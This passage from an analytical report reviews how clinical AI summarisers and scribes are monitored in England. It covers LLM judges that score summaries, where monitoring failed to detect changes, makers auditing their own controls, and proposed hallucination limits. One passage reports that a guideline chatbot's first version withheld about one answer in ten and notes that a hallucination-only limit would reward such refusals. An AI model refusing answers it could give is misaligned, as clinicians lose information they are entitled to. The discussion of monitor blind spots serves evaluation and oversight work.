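Summaries from the new model were more complete and more concise but less readable, and the judge criticised some of the information as "packed together". NHS England took this as evidence that monitoring can detect a model change but that people have to interpret the result. That is reasonable, but the update also failed the team's own test. The team had planned for groundedness to improve and for no measure to get significantly worse. Groundedness didn't change significantly, perhaps because it was already near its maximum,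 and readability fell. Given these limits, the release should have waited until someone had decided whether the drop in readability mattered.

The lower readability score may not have mattered much, because the team told the judge to rate readability for someone without clinical training. Medical terms therefore lowered the score, even though clinicians are among the tool's main users.

### Whether the automated judge can be trusted

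NHS England ran the same notes through the summariser and the judge 500 times to see how consistent the scores were. The groundedness score stayed at its maximum, but completeness scores varied so widely that the team decided its way of measuring completeness was probably inadequate. Both the summaries and the judge contributed to the variation, and the test couldn't separate their effects.

The team developed another check for omissions. Clinicians wrote 49 questions that a good summary should be able to answer. A language model answers each question twice, once from the original notes and once from the summary, and software compares the meaning of the two answers. If the notes contain the answer and the summary doesn't, the question scores zero. The check can detect only omissions that the questions cover, so it could miss a dropped allergy if none of them asks about allergies.

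NHS England did not check its judge against clinicians. It cites work by Croxford and colleagues in which a judge agreed with human ratings about 81.8% of the time, but that figure comes from another system and doesn't show how well NHS England's judge performs.

In the AI Airlock pilot, the medical technology company Philips had a language model score AI-written conclusions for 70 synthetic radiology reports, and two radiologists said whether they agreed with the scores. According to the MHRA, the radiologists agreed with 84% of the scores for clarity, 78% for groundedness and 75% for accuracy, but only 65% for completeness. The model often gave 9 out of 10, and it gave higher scores to conclusions that included recommendations, even ones the radiologists considered inappropriate, such as advice to operate.

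Completeness thus caused trouble in both studies. Automated judges seem least reliable for omissions.

### Changes that monitoring didn't detect

NHS England also introduced an invented disease halfway through a four-week set of synthetic notes. None of the scores changed. The summariser could infer the unknown word's rough meaning from the surrounding symptoms, and the judge had no information about the disease either.

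Monitoring may have missed a decline in quality, or the summaries may have been good enough that there was no decline to detect. The team then removed the symptoms and other context from the notes, leaving only the name of the disease, and completeness fell. But this tested the effect of having less information rather than the effect of a new disease. NHS England concluded that monitoring the incoming notes for unfamiliar content and responding quickly to users' complaints would work better than relying on the judge.

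Users' edits are another possible signal. An associated project recorded how much clinicians edited each summary before accepting it, and detected one model change that had made the summaries worse. A fall in edits is harder to interpret, because the summaries may have improved or the clinicians may have stopped checking them. Planted errors, as in the earlier test for warning fatigue, could distinguish the two.

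In the pilot, the company Newton's Tree ran a test at two hospitals of FAMOS, a system that tracks an AI product's data and its users' behaviour in real time. Across 180 reports, it found a pattern of overreliance at one hospital. The MHRA lists fatigue, time pressure, distraction and inexperience as contributing factors. The sample is small, but it comes from real workplaces, while NHS England used only synthetic notes and had no clinicians working under pressure. NHS England also did not score errors by severity, so its system could show a rise in errors but not whether they were dangerous.

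### What a maker's own audit can miss

All these controls have been tested only by the organisations that make or run them:

| Control | Who tested it | What judged the output | What the test left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartGuideline's refusals | AutoMedica | Human reviewers | Incomplete answers |
| The Shell | TORTUS AI | Software and GPT-5.2 | Omissions and misheard words |
| The Context Guardrail | TORTUS AI | Software and GPT-5.2 | Deliberate misuse by real users |
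| Checks after a model update | NHS England | Claude 3.7 | Real notes and severity |
| Monitoring for overreliance | Newton's Tree | FAMOS | Evidence from more than two sites |

Even if the organisations did the work honestly, their tests may miss the same errors as their products. The Shell removes text that the transcript doesn't support, and the precision score then counts any such text that remains. If both checks accept a doubtful inference, the Shell leaves it in and the score counts it as correct. Neither can detect misheard words, because both rely on the transcript.

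TORTUS AI reports precision but not recall, the share of relevant information that reaches the note. A filter that deletes text can raise precision while also removing true information. SmartGuideline's first version shows that a strict control can have this kind of drawback, and readers can't tell from precision alone whether the Shell has it too.

The company's routine checks have a similar gap. When a note's automated score is too low, an administrator can look at the note and transcript for up to 14 days before the software deletes them. People therefore review low-scoring notes and learn little about errors in the notes that pass. Clinicians could report those errors themselves, but participants in the MHRA's workshop thought many clinicians were unaware that Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of problems with medicines and devices, also covers software and AI.

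The background test of TORTUS used real consultations but did not follow the notes through to the patient's record. A prospective study in ordinary clinics could do so. Before the clinics began, researchers from outside the company would define a serious error and arrange, with patients' consent, to keep the recordings. They would then draw notes at random, regardless of score, and compare the recording, the draft and the signed note for each.

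The first comparison would show what the scribe invented, omitted or misheard, and the second what the clinician corrected. Running the filter on only half the consultations would show whether clinicians read less carefully when they know it is there. With 400 notes, a measured error rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. Clinicians may check more carefully when they know researchers are watching, so the study would need to run long enough for their usual habits to return.

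### Sorting uses by risk

Some participants in the MHRA's workshop on hallucinations wanted to sort uses of language models into three zones:

| Zone | Uses | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| No-go | Those where an error could have severe consequences | No use without human oversight |
| Caution | Clinical documentation and summaries | Close human supervision |
| Safe | Administration, help with research, patient engagement | Lighter control |

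The scheme is easy to explain and would help a regulator or hospital decide which tools to examine first. A hospital with one safety officer doesn't have time to examine an appointment reminder as thoroughly as a tool that suggests diagnoses.

The boundary between the top two zones is less clear than their names suggest, because "no-go" rules out unsupervised use and the caution zone also requires supervision. Supervision may also weaken as people come to trust a product, as the MHRA's second-phase report warns. A use could then become too risky for its zone without any change to the software.

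Products can also move between zones. Numan, a digital health company, brought a weight-loss chatbot called Nu to AI Airlock. Workshop participants were comfortable with general advice on diet and exercise, which would count as patient engagement. They became less comfortable when the scenarios had Nu explain a user's blood results and remember their health history. Additions that could each look minor could together turn a wellbeing coach into something closer to a medical device. A zone based on the product's label would not reflect this change, so somebody has to reassess the whole product whenever its functions change.

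The setting matters too. The workshop group pointed out that a false statement in a summary for a large meeting can spread further than the same statement in a summary for one doctor. Sorting by document type would put both summaries in the caution zone.

### Fixing a hallucination limit before approval

Participants at the same workshop discussed setting an acceptable hallucination rate before a product is approved, then monitoring the rate after release. This would prevent a company from waiting for its results and then deciding they were good enough. It would also give hospitals a definite figure at which to stop using the product.

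A percentage limit means little unless the regulator specifies what is being counted. With both controls on, TORTUS had drift in about 1.3% of chunks and 20% of notes, so it would meet a 2% limit per chunk but far exceed a 2% limit per note. NHS England's case study notes that a rate per word can fall because the AI writes more, while a rate per note penalises long, complex notes. It recommends counting critical errors per document, which requires people to agree on which errors are critical.

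A limit on hallucinations alone would also reward systems for refusing to answer. SmartGuideline's first version would have passed because it produced no hallucinations, even though it withheld one answer in ten. A second limit, on omissions, would remove that incentive, but omissions are harder to count.

Low limits also require large tests. A limit of 0.5% would take about 600 answers with no hallucinations, more answers than either version of SmartGuideline had.

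The choice of limit is also disputed. Some members of the MHRA's expert committee wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100, but clinicians admitted they couldn't guarantee 99% accuracy themselves. A limit stricter than human performance could keep out a product that would improve the records, but one that only matches it may be too lenient if the product's errors are more serious or harder to spot. The committee discussed combining the frequency of errors with their severity. The TORTUS study did not propose a limit for drift.

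Many AI scribes don't go through an approval process where a limit could be applied. TORTUS is a Class I device, the lowest-risk category, so its maker certifies it without an outside assessment. Under the MHRA's July guidance, some scribes aren't medical devices. Hospitals could instead put a limit in their contracts, along with the right to test on their own notes whether the scribe stays within it.
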